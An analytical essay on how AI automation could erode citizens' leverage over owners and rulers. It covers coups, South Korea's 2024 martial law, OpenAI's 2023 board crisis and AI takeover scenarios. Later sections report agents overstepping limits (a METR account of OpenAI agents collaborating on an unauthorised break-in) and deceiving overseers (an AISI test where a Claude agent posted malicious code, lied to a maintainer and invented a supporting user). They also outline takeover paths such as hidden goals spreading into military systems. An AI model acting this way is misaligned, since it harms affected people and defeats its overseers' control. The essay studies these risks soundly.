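In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their framework would have failed. Both sides thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and that nobody should let current AI run nuclear weapons or make a government's decisions. They still disagreed widely about the longer term. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

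The statement included a shared prediction that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, AI did so more than two years before then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject, in November 2026. Four months earlier, Narayanan had told his audience that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries.

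He could fairly reply that a computer can check a proof, and that he had expected AI to keep improving at tasks whose answers can be checked. A decision about how a hospital should use its budget can't be checked that way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025), also says a breakthrough should not count against them, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with them about today's systems, calling it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

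AI that speeds up AI research is a bigger threat to the argument. The guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might be about to meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November says that it had met the definition, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

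*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. This seems right, since an employer's dependence on supervisors could last for fifteen years and then end over the next two.

Narayanan has shifted his position somewhat in response. In his September note, he calls the need for people in AI research "a good thing" that is essential for keeping control, and says a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could break the balance. He suggests regulating that loop directly. Citizens would then rely on a rule as well as on slow adoption, and the company with the most to gain from breaking the rule could do so inside its own data centres. The openness about AI research that the joint statement demands would let outsiders detect a breach.

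### Tools without agents

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (August 2025) describes two futures in which people choose to build something other than AGI, so neither depends on AGI arriving slowly. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios after interviewing technologists, economists and policy specialists. They present both as plausible futures to explore and don't claim that either is likely.

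In the Tool AI scenario, companies build powerful, often specialized systems that help people without acting on their own. They might deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI, such as faster scientific progress. Employers and governments would still need human judgement, since these systems wouldn't decide what to do next.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who contributed to the scenario, gives a more exact definition in *Keep The Future Human*. AI can be autonomous, general or highly capable. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do little else, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre opposes building systems that fully combine all three. He writes that tools can still hurt people, but that the danger is like that of a chainsaw rather than a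 pet tiger.

An owner who wanted to remove the person working with an AI could do so rather easily. Narayanan points out that the AI industry hardly distinguishes agents that work with a person from agents that replace one, and that running the first kind unattended may be enough to turn it into the second. Companies have also already used AI with some autonomy. If AI already writes nearly all of a company's code, a law that limited it to making suggestions would take away something the company uses every day.

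A country that passed such a law alone would expose its companies to foreign competitors with no such limits. It could protect its home market, at some cost, but it couldn't stop another country from building AGI. So the Tool AI scenario may work without a treaty for a while, but preventing AGI everywhere would probably require an agreement much like the ones the scenario was meant to avoid.

### Decentralised defence

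Foresight's other scenario is named after d/acc, or decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contributed to the scenario. In it, society speeds up technologies that protect people, builds privacy into its infrastructure and leaves much of the coordination to local groups. The aim overlaps with the first two parts of Drago and Laine's programme to avert, diffuse and democratize. A ruler would need people's consent more than today, because it would be harder to spy on them or cut off their services.

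If a town has its own solar panels, encrypted messaging and a copy of an open AI model, a government can't silence critics there by ordering a company to hand over their messages or close their accounts. It has to send police officers or machines. That makes repression more expensive and gives people the time to organise that Soviet citizens never had.

But the town still has nothing the government needs. If the state lives on revenue from AI companies, it loses little by ignoring the town or putting a fence around it. The town also has to replace its chips eventually, and only a few manufacturers make good ones. Decentralised defence is therefore better at protecting leverage people already have than at creating it.

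On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Erkers discussed combining the two scenarios. They conflict somewhat, since somebody has to check that nobody is training AGI, and d/acc exists largely because its supporters distrust central control. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same dilemma with open models, which make it harder for a few people to monopolise AI but could also make a superintelligence harder to contain.

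### Income, ownership and off-switches

If employers stopped needing people, citizens could still have power as owners. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, economic researchers at Epoch AI, sort the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce the income. All of the proposals might pay the same amount in an ordinary year, but the difference in control would matter if someone wanted to stop the payments.

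| Proposal | What citizens can do | How someone could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Vote for politicians who tax companies | Cut the payment, or let it grow more slowly than the economy |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Vote for politicians who run the fund, which can vote as a shareholder | Appoint loyal managers, or spend the money on something else |
| Individual shareholdings | Vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state | Seize or tax the shares, or buy out people who need cash |
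| Machines with owner-controlled off-switches | Stop, redirect or even destroy equipment | Disable the switches, or build new machines without them |

A basic income gives people money but no new leverage, because they have nothing to withhold except their votes, which they already had. The citizen's dividend in Plan A has the same weakness. A sovereign wealth fund can be powerful, perhaps more so than millions of scattered shareholders, but its power belongs to whoever runs it. A government that no longer feared the voters would control both the fund and the payments. The fund would still be better than a tax if a company tried to move abroad, because a shareholder can collect dividends wherever the company goes.

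Individual shareholdings give citizens some leverage over companies if the shares carry votes and enough people vote together. They help less against a ruler, who may control the courts that enforce shareholders' rights. Citizens might also sell their shares, as some Kuwaitis did, especially if they faced a sudden medical bill. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as a possible answer.

They also give reasons for the state not to just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Some people would save too little or invest badly, and buying control might be cheaper in bulk. The most interesting reason is that widespread ownership could protect people who own nothing, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect a gun owner's neighbours from the state.

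Only the off-switch gives citizens something close to a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would be extremely dangerous, and they use it mainly to show what direct control would mean. A rough calculation shows both its strength and its main weakness. Suppose citizens can switch off a fraction *c* of the country's productive equipment, and a fraction *p* of them, who own equal amounts, take part. If all the equipment is equally productive and there are no spares, they stop

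*c* × *p*

of national output. With half of the equipment under citizens' control and 40% of them taking part, a fifth of the economy stops, which few governments could ignore.

If the amount of equipment doubles every year and none of the new machines have switches, then after three years citizens control one-sixteenth of it, and the same strike stops 2.5% of output. This can happen without the ruler confiscating anything or breaking a promise to any owner. Shareholders face the same problem if most of the growth happens in new companies they own no part of. Workers didn't have this problem because every new hire could also walk out, but a new machine has an off-switch for citizens only if somebody is made to install one.

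A ruler could also use cruder methods, such as hacking the switches or sending robots to remove them. A small group of owners could hold the country to ransom by shutting down power stations. The switches would be most useful if they covered the machines a ruler would send, but a government would resist that more than anything else on the list.

Trammell and Ho also give a reason to worry less. Developed countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. Rich taxpayers accept this partly because each of them pays for a legal system that makes the others pay too, and such an arrangement could last indefinitely. But the same reasoning implies that people could rely forever on voluntary gifts from robot owners, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes that.

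Pensioners are a weak precedent for citizens doing well after AI replaces their labour. They vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owner of a robot factory has less reason to support poor people without shares, because he does not expect to become one. Pensions show that people can do well without useful labour in a country where others still work and elections are honest. This is encouraging for the early years of a transition but is little evidence about the later ones.

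### Voters who can check what they hear

Votes are the one source of leverage that doesn't require people to be productive or rich, and AI might make votes count for more. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how this could happen and how it could go wrong. In the good scenario, citizens have AI agents that check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. Such checks used to take time and expertise. Politicians who expected them would have more reason to avoid dubious claims.

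Lionel Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made them better informed and better at telling true statements from false ones, but only by about as much as an ordinary internet search did. People have had search engines for decades without politicians becoming noticeably more truthful, so any benefit from AI would have to come from making checks easier or more frequent rather than better.

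His other example is more promising because it does work that hardly anyone would do by hand. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, checks the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes suspicious ones. Similar tools could track ministers' business interests or public contracts, and could help people who found the same problem in different towns find each other.

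In the formula from *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, all this improves only coordination. A politician fears Rosie because voters can remove him, or because a prosecutor might read the results. If he could rig the vote count, voters would know more about what he had done but couldn't vote him out.

The bad scenario uses much the same technology. Near the end of the East German regime, the Stasi secret police had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants for some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Page argues that AI could assign an agent to every citizen for a fraction of the cost. The agent could read what people wrote, perhaps listen to their conversations, look for early signs of disloyalty, and then warn the person or alert the authorities. A regime would also no longer depend on human staff and informants, who might become lazy or change sides. Page mentions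 a study of government purchases in China which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition.

Page's good scenario requires AI that serves the person using it, with enough transparency and competition to stop AI companies from slanting its answers. A ruler could try to undo this by pressing the companies to change what their AI says about him, much as OpenBrain secretly instructs its public model in *AI 2027*. He could also demand records of what citizens had asked, which would show who was organising and against whom. Running an open model on their own computers would help citizens avoid this, which is one reason to want some of what d/acc offers. Or he could leave the AI alone and stop publishing parliament's expense claims. Rosie can't check secret receipts, so voters would have to force their release by the methods they used before AI.

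## Whose cooperation is needed last

A ruler or company that no longer needed most people would still need some of them. Accounts differ on which group would be needed longest, partly because the groups do different jobs. A coup plotter may need soldiers for one night and technicians every day afterwards, while AI researchers are needed only until AI can do their research.

| Group | What it could withhold | What would replace it | Where it matters most |
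|---|---|---|---|
| Top executives | Decisions, money and access to the AI | AI that runs companies better, if boards choose it | *The Intelligence Curse*, as the last people left in most companies |
| Soldiers and police | Force | Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance | Davidson and colleagues; Plan A until about 2040 |
| Staff of the leading projects | Research, and silence about what the AI is doing | AI that does AI research | *AI 2027* and Kastner's coup story |
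| Chip and power workers | New chips, or electricity | Automated plants | No account in any detail |
| Manual workers | Building, repairs and transport | Robots | The race ending of *AI 2027* |
| Officials who must sign | Legal authority | Loyal appointees, AI or a forged document | *Gradual Disempowerment* and the safeguards against coups |

Executives are indispensable and can withhold a great deal, but in most of these accounts they are the people who gain, so their leverage is little reassurance to anyone else.

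Chip workers and power workers may seem to have similar leverage, but their strikes would work differently. If chip factories stop, the existing chips keep running. Suppose a country's computing power normally doubles every *D* months and production stops for *m* months. The country then has

2^(−*m* / *D*)

of the computing power it would otherwise have had. With a doubling every year, a three-month strike leaves it only 16% short, which would hurt a company in a close race but not a ruler who already had enough. Power workers could stop a data centre within minutes, though they might also cut off homes and hospitals and lose the public's sympathy.

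Manual workers keep their leverage until robots can do their jobs, and probably lose it soon after. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots still need a lot of technical progress to match people at every task, but once they can, few people could afford to work for as little as a robot costs.

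Project staff and officials might have to act while their replacements are being prepared. In one of Davidson and colleagues' illustrations, engineers want ethical limits on an AI that will replace senior engineers. Managers answer that this would harm productivity, and the finished system follows any legal instruction. In another, officials resign in protest when a popular president fills the government with loyal AI, and he carries on without them. Resigning is a strong threat only if nobody else can do the work, and otherwise it removes people the ruler would have had to dismiss.

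### Coups as a coordination problem

Davidson relies on the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied how soldiers choose sides in a coup. Singh's *Seizing Power* uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains his main idea, that a coup is a coordination game in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing. The stronger or more popular side can therefore lose.

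A simple calculation, which is not Singh's own, shows how far this can push an officer against his own wishes. Let *p* be the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, *c* what he loses if he joins and it fails, *d* what he loses if he resists and it succeeds, and *v* how much he dislikes taking part. He joins if

*p* > (*c* + *v*) / (*c* + *d*)

If *c* and *d* are both 10 and *v* is 4, he joins a coup he dislikes if he thinks it has more than a 70% chance of succeeding. If *v* is 10 or more, he never joins.

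Plotters therefore try to raise *p*. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. On AXRP, Davidson described a common method in which the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. This works best when the people who matter are few enough to meet in one room.

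The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that one of the coup attempts Singh uses as an example failed because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Loyalty seems to have mattered more than messages in that case. An army has some officers like these, with a high *v*, because it recruits thousands of people with different consciences. If the units were automated, a designer would choose *v* for all of them at once.

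Singh's theory is also mainly about who wins in the first hours or days of a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. Soldiers could put that government in office, but it needed many other people to run the country. A ruler with capable enough AI might not need those people.

### When security forces stop obeying

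Protesters face the opposite problem, because they need soldiers to stop supporting a ruler already in power. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. When a regime used violence against a campaign, such defections more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success.

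Soldiers defected in only about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials may change sides when soldiers don't, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. If so, a ruler with a robot army might still fall because civil servants stopped working, unless he had automated their jobs too.

Researchers expected peaceful protest to make defection more likely, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think earlier studies lumped together several kinds of disloyalty. They found that peaceful campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking matters for AI because a commander can't easily tell whether human soldiers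 are reluctant or confused, but he could read a robot's logs.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found misreported results and no clear basis for the claim that peaceful campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. The dispute is about peaceful versus violent methods, so it doesn't directly affect the link between defection and success. But that link doesn't by itself show that defection causes success, since soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is already losing. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises a 2020 study in which defection depends on who the security forces think will win, much as in Singh's theory.

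Soldiers who defect may also want power for themselves. According to openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, senior Egyptian officers were privately asking liberal opposition groups as early as February 2013 whether they would approve of the army removing President Mohamed Morsi. The army removed him that July, after enormous protests, and its commander became president the next year. The protesters had needed the army's help and had no way to make it give up power afterwards.

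### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea offers a more encouraging case. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which has the power to demand an end to martial law. The verdict that later removed him from office found that he had told a commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside (translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*). Lawmakers got in anyway, some by climbing a wall, and voted to lift martial law. The troops left soon afterwards, and martial law ended about six hours after Yoon declared it.

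Much of the resistance was delay. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes a colonel who refused three times to let military helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody would clearly explain their purpose. The helicopters reached the Assembly more than an hour after the declaration. A lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024) said that troops at the election commission removed nothing because they essentially refused their orders. The lawmaker also said that a counterintelligence officer on his way to a deployment turned back at a motorway rest stop.

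In its verdict, translated by The Korea Herald, the Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Observers disagree about which mattered more. The essay *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the military's self-restraint stopped Yoon. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) also stresses the thousands of people who blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. The two probably reinforced each other, because a crowd gives reluctant soldiers a reason to act slowly. Robots built to obey would not have used the crowd as a reason to delay.

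Yoon declared martial law in South Korea without the legally required signatures of the prime minister and other ministers, and the troops deployed anyway. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon later falsified the official proclamation to hide that he had not let the cabinet deliberate properly. A required signature therefore protects people only if those who carry out the order check for it. An AI trained to follow the law might do this better than soldiers in a hurry, unless it was given a forged document.

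The Assembly's vote worked better, but its wording doesn't explain why. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that a president ignored a similar vote in 1952. The 2024 vote may have helped soldiers as a captured radio station helps plotters, by letting all of them learn at the same moment that martial law had lost its legal basis.

Not all of South Korea's security forces protected the public. Some soldiers broke windows to get into the Assembly, and the national police chief ordered a complete blockade. In September 2026 a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and eighteen years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Yoon received a life sentence for leading the insurrection and has appealed.

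Even some of the apparent refusals are disputed. The defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. One colonel won praise for telling troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly, but The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors have since charged him over the deployment and deny that he refused his orders. A court has yet to decide. The case shows how ambiguous delay can be, which protects soldiers who stall but makes it hard for anyone to rely on them.

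South Korea is an imperfect guide to other countries. Its people remember the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, where soldiers killed protesters under martial law, and no visible emergency justified the 2024 declaration of martial law. A president who gave such an order during a real war might find far more officers willing to obey.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The best-known case of AI staff using their leverage took less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, if the directors refused. More than 700 employees eventually signed. Altman returned, and most of the directors left.

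This shows how powerful a few hundred people can be when a company is worth little without them. They didn't have to strike, and the public played no part. But they used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board had removed, although the board existed partly to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. Whether or not the employees were right about Altman, this is worrying for citizens because the people a company can't do without may side with its boss against those who are supposed to supervise him. OpenBrain's employees do much the same in *AI 2027*, when their protest saves their chief executive from the White House.

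The employees' motives are hard to separate. Many trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their threat to quit was credible because another company wanted to hire them and OpenAI could not do its research without them. Neither condition holds in the story of Project Prometheus, where the project has no domestic rival to hire its researchers and soon stops needing them.

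### Thousands instead of millions

A small group's loyalty is much cheaper to buy than a large group's. Suppose a state with annual revenue of 100 billion crowns spends 1% of it to keep the people it needs loyal. That comes to 50 crowns each if it needs 20 million workers, but 200,000 each if it needs only 5,000 technicians and officers. The American dockworkers who struck in 2024 were entitled to seek protection for their own trade, and technicians in the same position would have even more reason to look after themselves.

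A ruler can also choose the members of a small group carefully. Financial News (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the former head of South Korea's military counterintelligence of blocking the promotion of generals who opposed martial law. The trial was still under way in September 2026. A government could not vet a whole workforce this way, but it could vet a few thousand people, especially with AI reading their messages.

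Thousands of people are still good at exposing a secret. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *r* of revealing a plot, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each person involved in a plot has a 0.1% chance (*r*) of revealing it, a plot involving ten people has a 1% chance of being exposed, and one involving 5,000 has a 99% chance. But if the ruler picks people who are ten times less likely to talk, the chance that a 5,000-person plot is exposed falls to 39%.

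Exposure also helps only if someone outside the group can act on it. South Korean soldiers who delayed gave lawmakers time to vote, and the lawmakers could expect the rest of the country to take the vote seriously. If only the few thousand people who run the power stations and data centres still had any leverage, a whistleblower among them could warn everyone else, but only the whistleblower's colleagues could do much about it.

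## Who ends up with the lost leverage

Citizens could lose their leverage to the people who own AI, to the governments that command it, or to AI systems themselves. The arguments for each outcome begin with machines taking over work that people could have refused to do.

| | Owners and executives | States and their leaders | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | AI replaces workers, so income moves from wages to owners | A government gets command of AI by buying it, regulating it or seizing it | People hand over decisions because AI makes them better |
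| Then | Executives need fewer staff who could refuse an order or expose a plot | AI replaces soldiers and officials who might disobey | People no longer understand the decisions, or the AI hides goals of its own |
| In the end | Owners can buy, bypass or take over the state | Leaders can ignore voters without fearing a strike or a mutiny | Nobody can correct the AI or switch it off |
| Who argues this | 80,000 Hours; Kastner, in his story of a quiet takeover | Davidson and colleagues | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Kulveit and colleagues; Paul Christiano |

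Several of these writers think more than one outcome is possible. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee of officials and executives takes control in one ending and the AI takes control in the other. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to gain leverage together.

Automation matters in every column because large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but a project of that size run by AI might need hardly any.

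### Could a company outgrow the state?

80,000 Hours describes a way for a company to win without a plot, simply by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. No company today earns even 1% of world GDP. If a company's share of world output starts at *s*, and its output grows each year by a fraction *a* while the rest of the world's grows by *b*, its share reaches 1 − *s* after

2 ln((1 − *s*) / *s*) / ln((1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*))

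years. A company that started at 1% and doubled every year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would produce half of the world's output after about 7 years and 99% after about 14.

Other countries could copy the company's methods, and it would probably run short of land or energy. The larger obstacle is political. For seven years the company would be smaller than the rest of the world combined, and its own government could tax it, break it up or send in the police. The company would have to keep that government friendly or unable to act against it for all seven years.

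### Company against government

In an open fight with AI companies today, the government would have most of the advantages. It commands the army and can change the law. Companies own the chips, but these sit in huge data centers that need permits and a lot of electricity, so officials could easily find them and cut the power. A company's best advantage is that it knows more than anyone about what its AI can do. It could exploit this secretly, as the chief executive does in Kastner's story, or make itself so useful that the government doesn't want to fight it.

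A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested some of this. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the law ambiguous in ways that could help either side, depending on what the government demanded.

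The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), a federal judge ruled in August that the designation violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with a company it called a danger. But the Pentagon had made a separate designation under another statute, which an appeals court upheld in September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting.

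The two uses that Anthropic refused would greatly reduce citizens' leverage, so the company, whatever its reasons, was protecting citizens from their government. It held out for months because judges were willing to hear its case. That is mildly encouraging, but the Pentagon could get what it wanted from any supplier willing to sell AI without those limits.

President Trump told TIME in September 2026 that he would not nationalise the leading AI companies but might take shares in them (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His government already owned 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. A small shareholding would not let a president command the AI, but it would give the state an income from it. If Andersen and Ross are right about oil, the danger to democracy grows when rulers control the profits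 themselves. The same purchase could also start a public fund that paid every citizen, so its effect depends a lot on who controls the shares.

Others want the state to own the AI companies outright. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not own it. The AI Futures Project reader who expected a government takeover pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol, so drastic measures are conceivable there. The R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control or public ownership. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls. But a government that owned advanced AI might no longer need human soldiers and officials, which was not true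 of governments that owned radio stations.

A government seizure of an AI company could work better later than it would now. If the government took over OpenAI today, the researchers could leave, as they threatened to do when the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, and the government would own a company it couldn't run. Once AI did the research, their departure would matter much less. But by then the company's AI might also be good enough to persuade ministers not to seize it.

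Executives and politicians can share power instead of fighting over it, with executives supplying the AI and politicians the legal authority. This is roughly how the Oversight Committee works in *AI 2027*. Such a partnership seems more likely than a company ruling alone, unless the company has secretly made the government's own AI systems loyal to it. Citizens would also find a partnership difficult to oppose, because measures against one partner can strengthen the other. For example, 80,000 Hours says that government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official. A president who feared a coup by an AI company might put his allies in charge of it, which would give him the means to stage one himself.

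### Rulers who depend on AI

Davidson argues that an AI-enabled coup and a takeover by misaligned AI would follow nearly the same path. In an AI takeover, the hidden goals come from faulty training instead of a human plotter, but they could spread to later systems and reach the army just as a hidden loyalty to a plotter could. Some safeguards would therefore work against both. For example, an auditor looking for a chief executive's secret instructions might also find goals that nobody intended.

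Others think a human plotter would make it easier for AI to take over. He would have to trust his AI to seize power for him, and he couldn't ask many people to supervise it because most would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could exploit this by offering ambitious people its help against their rivals. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* predicts that power will go to the few people who give orders to the machines, but "probably not for long", because their own AI would replace them.

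The ruler himself might not know whether he or his AI held power. If the AI put him in office, that would be some evidence of its loyalty, since it had passed up an excellent chance to rule without him. But a misaligned AI might keep him there for as long as a human head of state was useful, for instance in dealing with other countries. 80,000 Hours sees some hope in this uncertainty, because people who fear that AI might turn on them could be less willing to attempt a coup with it.

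Some people who worry about AI takeover have asked whether a coup might be the lesser evil, since it could end a reckless race between companies. Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover without a coup, *r* the chance of one after a coup, and *h* the harm of a human takeover as a fraction of the harm of an AI takeover. The coup reduces the expected harm only if

*r* + (1 − *r*)*h* < *p*

If *p* is 30% and *h* is 10%, the coup would have to bring the risk of an AI takeover below about 22%. A plotter who had just removed the people supervising his AI would be more likely to raise that risk than lower it. The value of *h* is also disputed. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson suggests that it could be more than 100%. One commenter replied that people had already considered the question and concluded that rule by humans would probably be better on average. Most citizens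 would have no say after either kind of takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human owners would stay in charge, even if AI had no hidden goals, because competition would push the owners to delegate until they were no longer in control. David Duvenaud, a coauthor, made two historical comparisons in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

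The comparison with aristocrats is weak because they owned land when the money was in factories, while the owners in this argument own the AI itself. Kings are a better comparison, since they kept their titles but lost their power. But they lost it to people who wanted something and had leverage of their own, such as parliaments that could refuse taxes. AI that reliably did what its owners intended would not bargain with them. This and two points that Davidson and Greenblatt argue, that owners would receive the income and could ask their AI for warnings, are the strongest reasons to think aligned AI would keep its owners in charge. Owners could still lose control if competition punished everyone who paused to ask, but only if they were also unable to agree on limits and unwilling to accept a smaller share of the market.

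### Whether AI does what its developers want

All of this assumes that developers can build AI that reliably follows their intentions, and the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's agents worked together on a break-in at another company without OpenAI's authorisation.

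Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter, and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He put the chance at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

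In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, which means people would depend on systems they can't yet fully trust for a way to make later systems trustworthy.

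These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. His examples of bad behaviour are easier to assess. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his account of a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, lied to the project's maintainer and invented a user to support its side. The agent was trying to complete a task people had given it, so the case is better evidence of recklessness than of a wish to rule. But an owner or a president couldn't safely give control of an army to AI that behaved like this.

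Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Davidson used a similar comparison to argue for letting aligned AI make big decisions. They disagree less than it seems, because Davidson assumes the adult is on the child's side, and Hinton argues that nobody knows how to ensure this.

If Christiano is right about the timing, AI could take control while most people still had jobs. Three years would also be too short for a company to outgrow the world at the rates in the calculation above. The people most likely to gain the lost leverage in that time would be those who already run a government or a leading AI company, and they might not keep it for long.

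### What the winner would still want from citizens

Owners who no longer needed workers would mainly want people to leave their property alone. As long as the owners relied on public courts and police to protect it, voters could still elect a government that taxed them or bought their companies. This makes rule by owners the easiest outcome to undo, if it happens in a working democracy. It would become much harder to undo if the owners had their own robots for protection.

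A political leader would want obedience and probably admiration. A ruler's wish to think well of himself might give people some protection, as it does in Laine's story. 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents, though he might still do so out of spite or ideology. He could also afford to make everyone rich.

People have often got a second chance when a dictator died or lost a war, but AI could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. A single government that dominated the world would also have no foreign enemies to weaken it. A new generation of leaders might still decide to share power, but citizens could not force them to.

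AI systems in control might want people to do physical work until there were enough robots to do it. After that, AI with different goals could still trade with people, since both sides can gain from an exchange, but people would need something to sell and a way to enforce the deal. Even AI that cared about people might govern without asking them, and *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* compares life under such AI to being a pet. Whether people were disempowered relatively or absolutely would depend on what the AI valued.

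Christiano calls an AI takeover the end of human self-determination, even if everyone survives it. People could not wait for the AI to die or hope that its generals would desert it, as they could with a human dictator. They could regain control only if the AI had a reason to give it back, or if someone had kept a way to switch the AI off that it could not disable.

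## Which assumptions make the accounts differ

The main accounts disagree about what citizens lose first, how fast they lose it and whether they could get it back.

| Account | What starts the loss | What goes first | How long it takes | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
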